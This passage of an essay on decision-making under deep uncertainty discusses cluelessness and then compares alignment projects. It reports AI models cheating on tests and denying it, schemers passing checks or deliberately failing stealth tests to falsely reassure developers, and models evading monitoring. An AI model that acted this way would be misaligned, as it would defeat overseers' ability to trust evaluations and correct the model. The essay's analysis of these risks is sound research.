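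Much depends on this thesis. A project that visibly saves 100 lives, and whose later effects will either save or cost a million, does good in expectation if those later effects have more than a 49.995 percent chance of being good. The project easily meets that threshold if visible benefits make later benefits slightly more likely than not, but misses it if they make later harm more likely than later benefit by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Chappell offers the thesis as common sense, which may be reasonable for saving lives and helping people govern themselves. The commenter observed that it is only one consideration among many, and that human survival, for instance, currently means immense suffering for farmed animals.

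Another reader tried to use DiGiovanni's objection to symmetry (repeated in his June summary, *Cluelessness*) against him. The reader argued that if discovering one effect gives us information about those still undiscovered, we can correct our estimates and act on them. But we can know that the balance of effects has shifted without knowing in which direction.

People who trust their best guesses can compare AI safety with bednets in the usual way, and the comparison may well favor AI safety because the future is so large. DiGiovanni warns in *Cluelessness* that people who compare total consequences must account for as many strange considerations as they can, including the ones that make them uncomfortable. He notes that several writers have argued that mainstream work on existential risk is still justified after accounting for these considerations, but he wants them to make the case much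 more carefully. The value correlation thesis supports bednets more directly, because people can see the benefits. It is harder to apply to AI safety research. For example, Christiano was trying to do a different kind of good with RLHF than its most visible result, a popular chatbot.

### Preferences that come in degrees

Vinding accepts sets of probabilities but rejects the way DiGiovanni uses them. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he objects to treating maximality as the only test of whether there is more reason to choose one action than another. In one case, a group of people will be tortured for life unless somebody acts, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because acting is slightly worse under some of the probability functions in the representor. If a trivial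 piece of evidence then ruled out the extra nanosecond, maximality would suddenly require acting. Vinding finds it implausible that a nanosecond could block the case for acting, or that such trivial evidence could change the verdict so abruptly. He proposes instead that one action can be better than another to some degree.

As an illustration, he offers a formula for comparing an action with doing nothing. Let L and U be the lowest and highest expected values of the action. If L is negative and U is positive, its degree of betterness is

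D = (U + L) / (U − L).

This is the midpoint of the range divided by half its width. It comes close to 1 when nearly all of the range is above zero, and close to −1 when nearly all of it is below. In the earlier bednet example, the advantage of nets over the alternative ran from −940 to 1,060 healthy years, so

D = (1,060 − 940) / (1,060 + 940) = 120 / 2,000 = 0.06.

The longer-lasting net, which added 10 healthy years, raises D from 0.06 to 140 / 2,000 = 0.07. This slightly strengthens the case for nets, whereas under maximality the improvement didn't affect the choice between charities. Greater uncertainty about the remote effects would weaken the case but not eliminate it. If those effects ranged from −10,000 to 10,000 instead of from −1,000 to 1,000, D for the original net would fall from 0.06 to 0.006.

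Mogensen was unsure what the degrees measure. Maximality is meant to determine whether one should prefer A to B, which looks like a yes-or-no question. DiGiovanni's objection is more damaging in practice. He sees no reason to think that the top of the range is either further from zero than the bottom or nearer to it. In the bednet example, if each end could be wrong by 100 years, D could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.16, so its sign would again be unclear. Vinding replies that indeterminacy would still cover far fewer cases than under maximality, and that the most promising strategies have stronger arguments for them than against them.

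When neither of two actions is better under every probability function, Vinding compares them by subtracting one midpoint from the other and dividing by the sum of the half-widths. Clifton found that this rule is flawed because adding the same background to both actions can reverse the result. Vinding himself gave an example of this, using expected values under four probability functions.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
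|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The background is worth −1 under the first two functions and 1 under the others, whichever action the person takes. A has the higher midpoint when the background is left out, but B does when it is included. Vinding thinks this reversal may be defensible, because the comparison is meant to cover total outcomes. But it would mean that a donor's choice between two charities could depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither charity affects. Clifton suggested using the midpoint of the differences between A and B instead. That midpoint is zero here with or without the background, so the reversal disappears, although the rule can rank options in a circle. Vinding does not insist on his formula and leaves finding a better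 one to further research.

The formula also yields only very weak recommendations about AI safety. Suppose a near-term charity is worth between −940 and 1,060 units and a safety project between −1,000,000 and 1,001,000. Their midpoints are 60 and 500, so the formula favours the safety project, but only to a degree of about 0.0004. Lowering the top of the project's range by 1,000 units, or about 0.1%, would reverse the result. The formula always produces an answer, but the answer deserves little trust in a case like this.

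Vinding would begin with research to improve the estimates, and with building up money and capable people who can be put to many uses, rather than with either cause. Later he would spread resources across work that reduces suffering soon and more speculative projects, such as making future AI systems cooperative. DiGiovanni repeats his objection that building capacity could have large side effects. Vinding agrees that this makes the strategy far from robust, but says it only weakens the justification. Whether the remaining justification is enough to act on depends again on how vague the ends of the range are.

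### Ruling out actions that are never best

Thornley first attacks the normative premise. Suppose an option is not the best one available under any probability function in the representor. He thinks a person can be justified in preferring one of its rivals, even if no single rival is better under every function. His second argument grants the premises and uses DiGiovanni's own test to show that some preferences are justified after all. In outline, it runs as follows:

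1. Call an action "nowhere-optimal" if, under every probability function in the representor, some other available action has a higher expected value. It need not be the same rival each time.
2. A person can also choose by lottery, for instance by tossing a coin between two actions. The expected value of a lottery is the average of the expected values of the actions in it.
3. For every nowhere-optimal action, there is some lottery over other actions that has a higher expected value under every function. This is a known mathematical result, which holds under standard assumptions such as a finite number of actions.
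4. If one option is better under every function, a person can expect her idealised self to rank it higher, which is what DiGiovanni asks for.
5. She is therefore justified in preferring the lottery. If any available action is nowhere-optimal, the claim that no preference is ever justified is false.

The surprising third step works because one gamble does well under functions where another does badly. A coin toss between them can therefore beat a small safe benefit under every function, even though neither gamble does so alone.

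Thornley thinks that nowhere-optimal actions, which are not best under any function, are common. His example is giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. This would be best under some function only if it were at least as good as giving $4.99 or $5.01, and he doubts that reflection on one's evidence could single out $5. He then argues that if an action is uniquely best under at least one function, no other action or lottery can beat it under every function, so nobody is justified in preferring anything else to it. He concludes that it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal action and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under some function. To find a permissible action, a person can take the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, and maximise expected value with those.

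The donation example does not show that $5 is worse than some rival under every function, as the definition requires. If a cent makes no difference, $5 is exactly as good as $4.99 and $5.01, so reflection fails to single it out but does not make it worse. Another reader objected that the test would rule out every amount given to every charity. Thornley answered that extreme actions, such as giving away all one's money, can pass because there is no larger gift to compare them with. He conceded that they too might fail if one divides actions finely enough, for example by the millisecond at which one gives.

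Clifton called the argument neat and raised two further objections. First, a person who prefers a coin toss to a safe option knows that once the coin lands, she will no longer prefer the selected action to the safe option, so she needs a reason to carry out her plan. Second, he thinks that being best under one function is a very weak reason to take an action, and he doesn't want it to override other moral views. For example, staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function, while under another it would be terrible and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development would be best. Thornley agrees that other moral views can make an action permissible overall even when his rule forbids it.

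The argument seems to succeed against the claim that no preference is ever justified, provided that there is at least one nowhere-optimal action. It is much less help to a donor choosing a cause. AI safety may be uniquely best under one function, bednets under another and a campaign to stop AI development under a third, in which case all three are permissible. The more clueless she is, the more functions her representor contains, and the more actions are permissible. An even split between AI safety and bednets would not be permissible if each extra dollar to a cause did as much good as the last, because under any function she could do at least as well by giving everything to one of the two. Thornley would have her choose using the numbers she gives when forced to, which brings her back to her best guess.

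### What learning is worth

Some critics reply that even a clueless altruist has reason to learn more, because of the option value described earlier. *The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition entry, tests a version of this idea by simulation. It compares agents with exact probabilities to agents with imprecise ones, to see whether acting on best guesses leads to better results. In one of its models, an agent explores unfamiliar strategies for a while and then uses the best one it has found. With enough time, this works better than staying with familiar strategies.

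A critic of the essay granted this but replied that nobody knows how much time there is. Exploring also has side effects, and the gains have to outweigh them before time runs out. Suppose exploring takes ten years, with side effects worth between −3 and 3 units in each of those years, and then yields a strategy that gains 1 unit a year. Over T years, the total is between T − 40 and T + 20 units. Exploring is robustly good if there are more than 40 years, and indeterminate if there might be only 20. The critic added that becoming aware enough of what one has missed might take a very long time.

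The reply is stronger for exploration that changes the world, such as starting new organisations, than for reading and thinking, which have much smaller side effects. DiGiovanni's earlier examples of private research going wrong show that research doesn't always help. But if research were as likely to mislead as to inform, his years of work on cluelessness would give us no reason to believe his conclusion.

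The parties also disagree about what evidence would show that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. One participant who raised this question would be persuaded by better forecasts of the next ten years, because the participant thinks that skill over short periods carries over to longer ones. Someone who thinks that the distant future depends on different things would not be persuaded. No experiment now available can settle this disagreement, so more research may improve every estimate that people can check without changing anybody's mind about an action's total consequences.

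Bracketing also has a problem with learning, because a person who sets aside the distant future may never find out enough to take it into account again. A commenter on Clifton's post feared that such people would stick to small, safe projects and lose influence to those willing to guess. Another suggested a partial remedy, which is to set aside the unclear direct effects of research but still count the benefit of the information it produces. This works if the information will benefit different people from those the research directly affects. If they are the same people, the benefit must be large enough to outweigh the worst expected harm to them. Clifton says he and his colleagues do not yet have a satisfactory account of when to gather information that might change what a person brackets.

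For someone undecided between AI safety and bednets, the argument from learning is a reason to postpone part of the choice. In his summary, DiGiovanni advises people who accept his first two premises, but still think that saving resources or studying the question is justified, to do those things rather than popular projects that need arbitrary judgments. Waiting has a different drawback for each cause. A child who dies of malaria this year cannot benefit from better research later, and safety work postponed until after powerful AI arrives may come too late to matter.

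## Comparing alignment projects when nobody knows whether models will scheme

People choosing an alignment project can ask whether it makes an AI takeover less likely and whether it makes the whole future better. DiGiovanni's case study of AI control combines the two questions by also counting how good the future would be with and without a takeover.

A project can be robustly good at preventing takeover even if its effect on the whole future is unknown. Suppose it lowers the chance of a takeover by three in a million if models scheme and by one in a million if they do not. It then makes a takeover less likely whatever the probability of scheming. But suppose also that a future without a takeover could be anywhere from 20 units better to 5 units worse than one with a takeover, and nobody can say which. If models scheme, the project's effect on the whole future could then be anywhere from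 a gain of 60 millionths of a unit to a loss of 15 millionths, and better evidence about scheming would not settle whether it is a gain or a loss.

Someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover to protect people alive today may not need to answer questions about the distant future. It is still hard to tell what would prevent a takeover, and that question was central to the dispute over RLHF. But researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a method catches deceptive models.

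### Three kinds of project

A model could take over without scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a model might deceive people, or even try to escape their control, only because it wants a high score on its current task. Other models might come to want power without trying to game their training. Schemers are harder to detect, because they behave well in tests to hide their aims.

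The training that OpenAI and Apollo Research tried on o3 and o4-mini matters mainly if models scheme. In that case, if it works, it removes a very dangerous kind of deception. If models were never going to scheme, the training wouldn't have this benefit, and it could do some harm if it teaches them to recognise tests and hide their ordinary faults. OpenAI acknowledges in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that the results also depend on people being able to read and trust a model's written reasoning.

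Work on scalable oversight is more useful if models don't scheme. Scalable oversight means rewarding an AI system for the right behaviour even when people can't easily judge that behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants better ways to measure how well automated scoring handles tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving research advice. Better scoring helps if models become roughly what their training rewards. A schemer would earn high scores anyway while keeping its own aims, and better scoring might only make it more capable. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier survey, says that the big laboratories rely very heavily on scalable oversight, and that this will work only if capabilities don't jump suddenly and models don't learn wrong aims that nobody can correct.

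Other work might help in both cases. Neel Nanda's unfinished overview, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, has a separate heading for "Robustly Good Approaches". One candidate is the set of tests that Google DeepMind researchers describe in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which measure whether a model can work out its situation and whether it can get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully once it is in use, so a developer can cite the failure as evidence of safety. The tests are also useful if models don't scheme, because a model that cheats for a high score needs similar abilities to hide what it did.

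### Estimates of how likely scheming is

In 2023 Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model somewhat more capable than people that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. He assumed that developers had trained it with basic methods, first to predict text and then with RLHF on long and varied real-world tasks.

Carlsmith's main worry was that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme. Power helps with almost any goal, and performing well in training may be a good way to get power later. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. But scheming might not work, because training could keep changing the model's goals even while it schemed. Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, which may lower their scores and cause training to select against them. Carlsmith thought that training on shorter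 tasks might reduce the risk and that the risk would be higher with more powerful models.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post published by late 2025, lowers the estimated probability of scheming from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. The estimate is for the first AI systems able to make alignment research ten times faster, and it accounts for precautions that developers might take. The post's main evidence is DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 knows a lot about AI training and can reason for long enough to plan a takeover, but its written reasoning showed no scheming in ordinary training. The post attributes this partly to the human writing that models first learn from, which describes few people working hard at mathematics as part of a plot. Later training adds much less information, and most of it is about how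 to solve problems.

A critic replied that one OpenAI model had reasoned at length, in many environments, about what would earn a reward. The post's author answered that prompts in those environments pushed the model toward this behaviour. The critic thought R1 was harmless instead because it had no hidden aims and didn't work on tasks long enough for reward-seeking to become a problem. If so, R1 is weaker evidence about later systems that work for days at a time.

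*My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026) gave a much lower estimate for existing models, perhaps a 0.5 percent chance that the best ones inside AI companies in April 2026 were scheming fairly coherently. It expected that chance to be several times higher by the end of the year. It also gave about an 8 percent chance of incidents in which some copies of a model seriously pursue an aim badly at odds with what the developer and user want. The estimates of 0.5, 15 and 25 percent are for different systems, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher planning a two-year project needs an estimate for the models of two years from now.

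Much of the recent evidence is about misbehaviour that falls short of scheming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by UK AISI, and that most would not admit it when asked. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Cheating for a score doesn't show that a model aims to gain power later. But a CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that training may also inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring, which schemers would need to do.

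Tests that target scheming more directly are hard to interpret too. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found higher rates of scheming in more capable models, though the rates varied greatly between tasks. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, warn that behaviour in such tests may not occur in real settings, so they look for incidents outside the laboratory. They also define scheming more broadly than Carlsmith, as any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so a count of their incidents would not estimate the probability he puts at 25 percent.

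Developers have published their own assessments. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. METR (2026) reviewed the company's case for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

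Anthropic's case in August depended heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without anyone noticing, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains. Bayes' theorem shows why this matters. Suppose a person starts at 25 percent, honest models always pass a developer's checks, and schemers pass with probability h. After a model passes, the probability that it is a schemer is

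0.25h / (0.25h + 0.75).

If schemers pass the checks only one time in ten, a model that passes has about a 3 percent chance of being a schemer. If they pass nine times in ten, the chance is about 23 percent, and the checks provide almost no reassurance. People who have seen the same clean record can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model is scheming if they have different views of how well a schemer could hide.

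### A worked comparison

The numbers in the next table are fictional. One unit is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI takeover, and a negative number means the project makes a takeover more likely. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same scenario.

| Project | Models scheme | Models do not scheme | Expected value at 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
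| A: anti-scheming training | 10 | −2 | 1 | 8 |
| B: oversight research | −1 | 6 | 4.25 | 11 |
| C: stealth tests | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At Carlsmith's 25 percent, oversight research has the highest expected value, 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 6 = 4.25 units. If p is the probability that models scheme, the expected values are

- A: 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2
- B: −p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 7p
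- C: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p.

Oversight research has the highest expected value when p is below 37.5 percent, the stealth tests when p is between 37.5 percent and 5/11 (about 45 percent), and anti-scheming training when p is above 5/11.

Maximin nevertheless selects the stealth tests because they have the best worst result, 3, and minimax regret selects them because they have the smallest maximum regret, 6. Neither rule uses p, so someone following either would still choose the tests if p were 0.5 percent, even though oversight research would then be worth about 6 units in expectation and the tests about 3.

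The stealth tests are robustly good compared with doing nothing, because they help whether or not models scheme. They are not robustly good compared with oversight research, which does better if models don't scheme, or with anti-scheming training, which does better if they do.

Someone with imprecise credences can sometimes still choose between the projects. If their credences in scheming run from 0.5 to 25 percent, oversight research has the highest expected value across the whole range, so maximality rules out every other option. Someone whose credences run from 10 to 50 percent may choose any of the three projects but may not do nothing, because the tests are better than doing nothing at every credence in that range.

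The payoffs can matter as much as the probability. If anti-scheming training were worth 30 units instead of 10 when models scheme, it would overtake oversight research once the probability of scheming passed about 21 percent. A researcher who accepted Carlsmith's estimate would then choose anti-scheming training, while one who put the probability at 15 percent would choose oversight research. With the original payoffs, both would choose oversight research.

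### A weaker safe project and a divided budget

Now suppose that nobody can run the stealth tests, and the only safe project left is a short guide to existing monitoring tools, worth 1 unit whether or not models scheme. Maximin favours the guide, because the other two projects can do harm and doing nothing is worth 0. Minimax regret favours anti-scheming training, because it never falls more than 8 units short of the best option, whereas the guide falls 9 units short if models scheme.

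An organisation can do better than the guide by dividing its budget. If it spends 40 percent on anti-scheming training and 60 percent on oversight research, it gets

- 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4 units if models scheme
- 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 6 = 2.8 units if they do not.

Both figures are well above 1, and any split that gives anti-scheming training between about 18 and 62 percent of the budget does better than the guide in both scenarios. Thornley's argument about lotteries uses the same arithmetic, but a divided budget yields these amounts every time, rather than only on average as a lottery does.

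This calculation assumes linear returns, meaning 40 percent of the money buys 40 percent of the result. Suppose instead that 40 percent is too little to pay for a proper team and buys only a tenth of the benefit of anti-scheming training. The organisation would then get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units if models scheme, which is worse than the guide. Splitting the money works better if the first part of each budget does the most good.

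The 40/60 split is worse than the original stealth tests, which yield 4 and 3 units. But an organisation that can run the tests may do better by combining them with another project, depending on its decision rule. If it spends about 27 percent of its budget on anti-scheming training and the rest on the tests, its largest regret falls from 6 to about 4.4. Minimax regret therefore favours spending everything on the tests only when the organisation must choose a single project.

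A field can divide its work between very different specialities, which a single researcher can rarely do. Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) points out that overlap between approaches can provide useful redundancy. In a discussion of *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, one participant also wanted resources spread more evenly, partly because this would show which approaches work.

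If most of the field already works on oversight, a researcher who chooses anti-scheming training makes the field less vulnerable to scheming, even though her own project does harm if models don't scheme. But if returns are linear, her work adds the same amount whatever her colleagues do, so at a 25 percent probability of scheming she would maximise expected value by joining them in oversight research. She has a reason to work on something different if returns diminish, or if she cares about the worst result for the field as a whole.

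### Adding a scenario

The stealth tests might mislead people. The table left out this possibility and showed the tests helping in both scenarios, which made them look safe. Suppose models scheme and do badly on the tests to hide their abilities. The developer concludes that they can't scheme successfully, releases them sooner and relaxes its monitoring. The tests then make a takeover more likely, say by 8 units. If models scheme, the other projects have the same effects as before.

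| Project | Scheming, developer stays careful | No scheming | Scheming, tests falsely reassure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: anti-scheming training | 10 | −2 | 10 | 8 |
| B: oversight research | −1 | 6 | −1 | 11 |
| C: stealth tests | 4 | 3 | −8 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Doing nothing is now the best option under maximin, and anti-scheming training is the best under minimax regret. The stealth tests are no longer robustly good, even compared with doing nothing. These results changed because somebody thought of another scenario, without any evidence that it is likely.

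Expected value changes more gradually. Let q be the probability that the tests falsely reassure the developer if models scheme. If the probability of scheming is 25 percent, the tests are worth 3.25 − 3q units, so a q of 10 percent lowers their value only to 2.95. They are still better than nothing, and oversight research is still best. But once q exceeds about 7 percent, the tests no longer have the highest expected value at any probability of scheming.

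People can think of harmful scenarios for the other projects too. Anti-scheming training might teach a schemer to hide more carefully, which would lower its value of 10 and perhaps make it negative. Lempert and colleagues are willing to include impossible futures. This is reasonable if the goal is a plan that does well in most futures, since a few impossible ones hardly affect the count, but with maximin a single impossible future can determine the choice.

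A planner therefore needs a standard for deciding which scenarios to include. False reassurance seems to qualify because people can explain how it would happen and have seen parts of it. Google DeepMind designed its tests to support decisions about release, and models already recognise some tests. A scenario in which the guide to monitoring tools causes a takeover has much less support. This standard can't cover scenarios nobody has imagined, and DiGiovanni would say that these could still reverse the result.

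### Where the payoffs could come from

Anthropic's August report suggests one way to replace the fictional payoffs with estimates. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company considered separately how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether precautions would stop it. For many kinds of harm, Anthropic expects a misbehaving model to make more than one attempt, with some attempts taking place where the company monitors activity. It expects monitoring to catch at least one of them and staff to then prevent the harm.

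Suppose each of these four steps has a 90 percent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did. The precautions then work 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, of the time. A project that raised the chance of detection from 90 to 95 percent would increase this to about 69 percent. If schemers have a 1 percent chance of attempting a takeover that would succeed unless the precautions stopped it, and the project has a 3 percent chance of producing the improvement, it lowers the risk in the scheming scenario by

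0.036 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 11 in a million.

The total is 11 units, before subtracting any harm the project does. All these inputs are guesses, but people who disagree about the total can identify which step they dispute.

Researchers can test anti-scheming training by deliberately creating deceptive models and seeing whether the training makes them honest. The main difficulty is that artificial schemers may be easier to catch than natural ones. When Anthropic trained models to misbehave, their misbehaviour wasn't subtle. Such experiments can also confuse whether a model schemes of its own accord with whether it can scheme when given guidance. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates the two using simulated office tools and files. Training that reduces only the willingness to scheme may fail if circumstances later give the model a stronger motive. The models tested in *SchemeArena*, including o1 and Claude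 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best current ones.

Researchers can estimate the benefit of oversight research by giving judges questions that are too hard for them but that experts have already answered, then testing whether a new method leads the judges to reward correct answers more often. They could estimate the harm if models scheme by measuring how much the same method improves a model's general abilities. Neither result would show how a scheming model behaves when it no longer expects anyone to check its work.

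If nobody can estimate the effects of individual projects, *Defining alignment research* suggests relying on general features of valuable research, such as a focus on the worst case instead of average performance. Focusing on the worst case would favour anti-scheming training over a method that improves only the average score. But it would be a poor guide for someone who thought scheming very unlikely and trusted the payoffs in the first table.

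For stealth tests, researchers can give a model as much help as possible to evade oversight, then check whether it had failed the tests without that help. They also need to know how a developer will respond to a reassuring result, which they can't learn from any experiment on a model. They could look at how earlier results affected release dates and monitoring. Before starting work, they could also ask the developer to promise to keep its monitoring in place whatever the results.

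## Whether the demand for robustness favours low-impact research

With the stealth tests excluded, maximin selected a short guide to monitoring tools over two much larger projects. That looks like a poor use of a talented researcher, and it suggests a general objection to robustness. People who insist that a project do no harm in any scenario may end up choosing projects that have little effect.

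A limit on the worst acceptable loss can favour low-impact research. Suppose a funder refuses any project that could raise the chance of an AI takeover by more than 2 units, where a unit is one in a million. A new training method would lower that chance by 60 units if it works and raise it by 6 if it backfires. The funder can't fund the whole project, but she can fund a version one-third the size, which would lower the chance by 20 units or raise it by 2. If success and failure are equally likely, the limit has cut the expected benefit from 27 units to 9. A very small project meets the limit even if it does harm on average, as it would if it were equally likely to lower the chance by 1 unit or raise it by 2.

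Requiring a project to do good in every scenario can have a similar effect, because failing in any one of them rules the project out. Suppose an ambitious project has a 90 percent chance of doing good in each scenario, independently of the others. Its chance of doing good in all of them is about 59 percent with 5 scenarios, 12 percent with 20 (0.9^20), and half of one percent with 50. A modest project that affects less of the world might have a 99 percent chance of doing good in each scenario, and so about an 82 percent chance of doing good in all 20.

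Real tests are rarely independent. If a single fact, such as whether the project makes models more capable, determined the results of all 20, the ambitious project would pass them all 90 percent of the time. But a veto also takes no account of how badly a project fails, so a project with large gains in 19 scenarios and a trivial loss in the last is rejected just like one that does harm in all 20. People can apply only the tests they have thought of, so a project that nobody has examined closely may look safer than one that many people have argued about.

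### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 article for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended almost the opposite policy, which he called hits-based giving. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail, because he suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of philanthropy's good. In his example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths is as promising as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing.

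Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He thought any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest successes was probably wrong for this kind of giving, so he didn't require strong evidence or expert agreement. He also wanted few people to decide on each grant, because a compromise between many perspectives is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary. His worry about committees resembles the veto problem, except that the vetoes come from people rather than scenarios.

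He acknowledged that successes are easier to remember than failures, and that his examples show how large an effect philanthropy can have, not whether the effect was good. The second point matters a great deal for anyone who is clueless about total consequences, because the pill and the Green Revolution both changed the size of the human population, one of the effects Greaves could not evaluate.

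The arithmetic also assumes that a failed grant does nothing. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a later forum post, likewise described the policy as one in which 90 percent of grants have zero impact. But as Muehlhauser's example of a $1 million grant showed, a chance of harm can greatly reduce a grant's value. If Karnofsky's risky grant caused more than about 556 deaths whenever it failed, it would do more harm than good in expectation. The argument for accepting a 90 percent chance of failure is therefore much stronger for a vaccine that may not work than for a training method that may make models better at hiding their faults.

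Karnofsky recommended asking how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and investigating more carefully if the potential damage was serious. The funder's current statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It adds that the worst case should be acceptable, and that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer less risky grants because the staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. The disappointments it lists include gene-drive research that has not yet saved anyone from malaria and advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to win most of the proposed money. In these cases the benefit didn't arrive, but the grants didn't make things worse. Cases of harm would also be harder to recognise.

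When a funder picks the project with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10 units, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 units too high or 5 too low. The highest estimate will almost certainly be 15. This overestimation is called the optimizer's curse, and it is worse when the estimates are less reliable. If they were off by 50 units instead of 5, the highest would almost certainly be 60, and the funder would choose that project over a well-understood one worth 20, getting 10 units instead of 20. The remedy is to lower the unreliable estimates, not to reject every project that could go wrong. A speculative project may still have the highest estimate after the correction.

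### Preferring to miss good research

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues for much more caution. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do, to lead either to an existential catastrophe or to enormous benefits, with little in between. He therefore thinks people working on alignment should prefer false negatives to false positives. A false negative is believing that a method of alignment will fail when it would have worked, which causes some delay. A false positive is believing that a method will work when it won't, which could lead to an existential catastrophe.

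Suppose using a method that works gains 1 unit compared with waiting, and using one that fails loses 1,000. If p is the probability that the method works, the expected gain from using it is p − 1,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 99.9 percent. Karnofsky's willingness to accept a 90 percent chance of failure would be reckless in this case.

However, Karnofsky and Worley are mostly discussing different decisions. Karnofsky is choosing which research to fund, while Worley is arguing about which methods to trust with a powerful system. Worley blurs this difference in his abstract, where he describes a false positive as "pursuing research programs that will unexpectedly fail". If a research programme fails without anybody relying on its results, the loss is the money and the researchers' time, and Worley's argument gives no special reason to avoid that loss.

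Whether failed research stays harmless depends on how well people check it before use. Suppose a funder supports ten independent programmes, each with a 10 percent chance of producing a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If the checks miss 1 percent of failed methods, the chance that at least one gets through is about 9 percent. If they miss 20 percent, it is about 86 percent. Funding many long shots is therefore reasonable at the 1 percent miss rate but very dangerous at 20 percent. Scheming AIs make this worse because they would try to pass whatever checks people use.

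Worley also assumes that overlooking a good method only causes delay. This would be true if everyone waited until somebody had a safe enough method. But if a competitor would release an unsafe system in the meantime, overlooking a good method could be as disastrous as trusting a bad one. Extreme caution about research is therefore hard to justify in a race, even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe.

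Worley applies his policy to two philosophical assumptions. One is about whether there are moral facts. An AI must settle conflicts between people's values, and he imagines one that wrongly takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Both could have what they want, but the AI reasons that since each would deny the treat to others, they must not want it for themselves. An AI that denied all moral facts would avoid this mistake, though it might miss real ones. Worley recommends designing AI to be sceptical, because it can then change its mind in either direction.

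His other case is whether to assume that an AI will have a mind. A method that works on the AI's program and behaviour should work whether or not it has a mind, while a method that reasons with the AI about its values would fail if it had none. Assuming no mind therefore carries less risk of a false positive. But Worley rejects this assumption. He thinks that anyone who selects an AI for appearing aligned will select for the appearance, so methods of this kind will reliably fail. He concludes that researchers have to take the riskier option because the safer one has so little chance of success.

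This last step weakens Worley's argument for caution as a general policy. It is also doubtful, because people who reason with an AI about its values will still have to judge by appearances whether it agrees with them. But he is right that a method's low risk of misleading people is of little use if the method has almost no chance of working.

### What science funders have found

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides some evidence of what happens when funders are strict. It compares two ways of funding life science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports people rather than projects, gives them several years and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, have specified aims and shorter review cycles, and scientists who don't deliver may lose their funding.

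Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's investigators with government-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize-winners whose records most resembled the investigators', then looked at how each group's work changed. The institute's support raised the number of papers by about 40 percent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 percent. The investigators also produced about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. That is what one would expect if freedom led them to take more risks.

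The institute did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have noticed promise that their records didn't show. It also gave them generous and stable support, so the study is better evidence for the whole programme than for its tolerance of failure alone.

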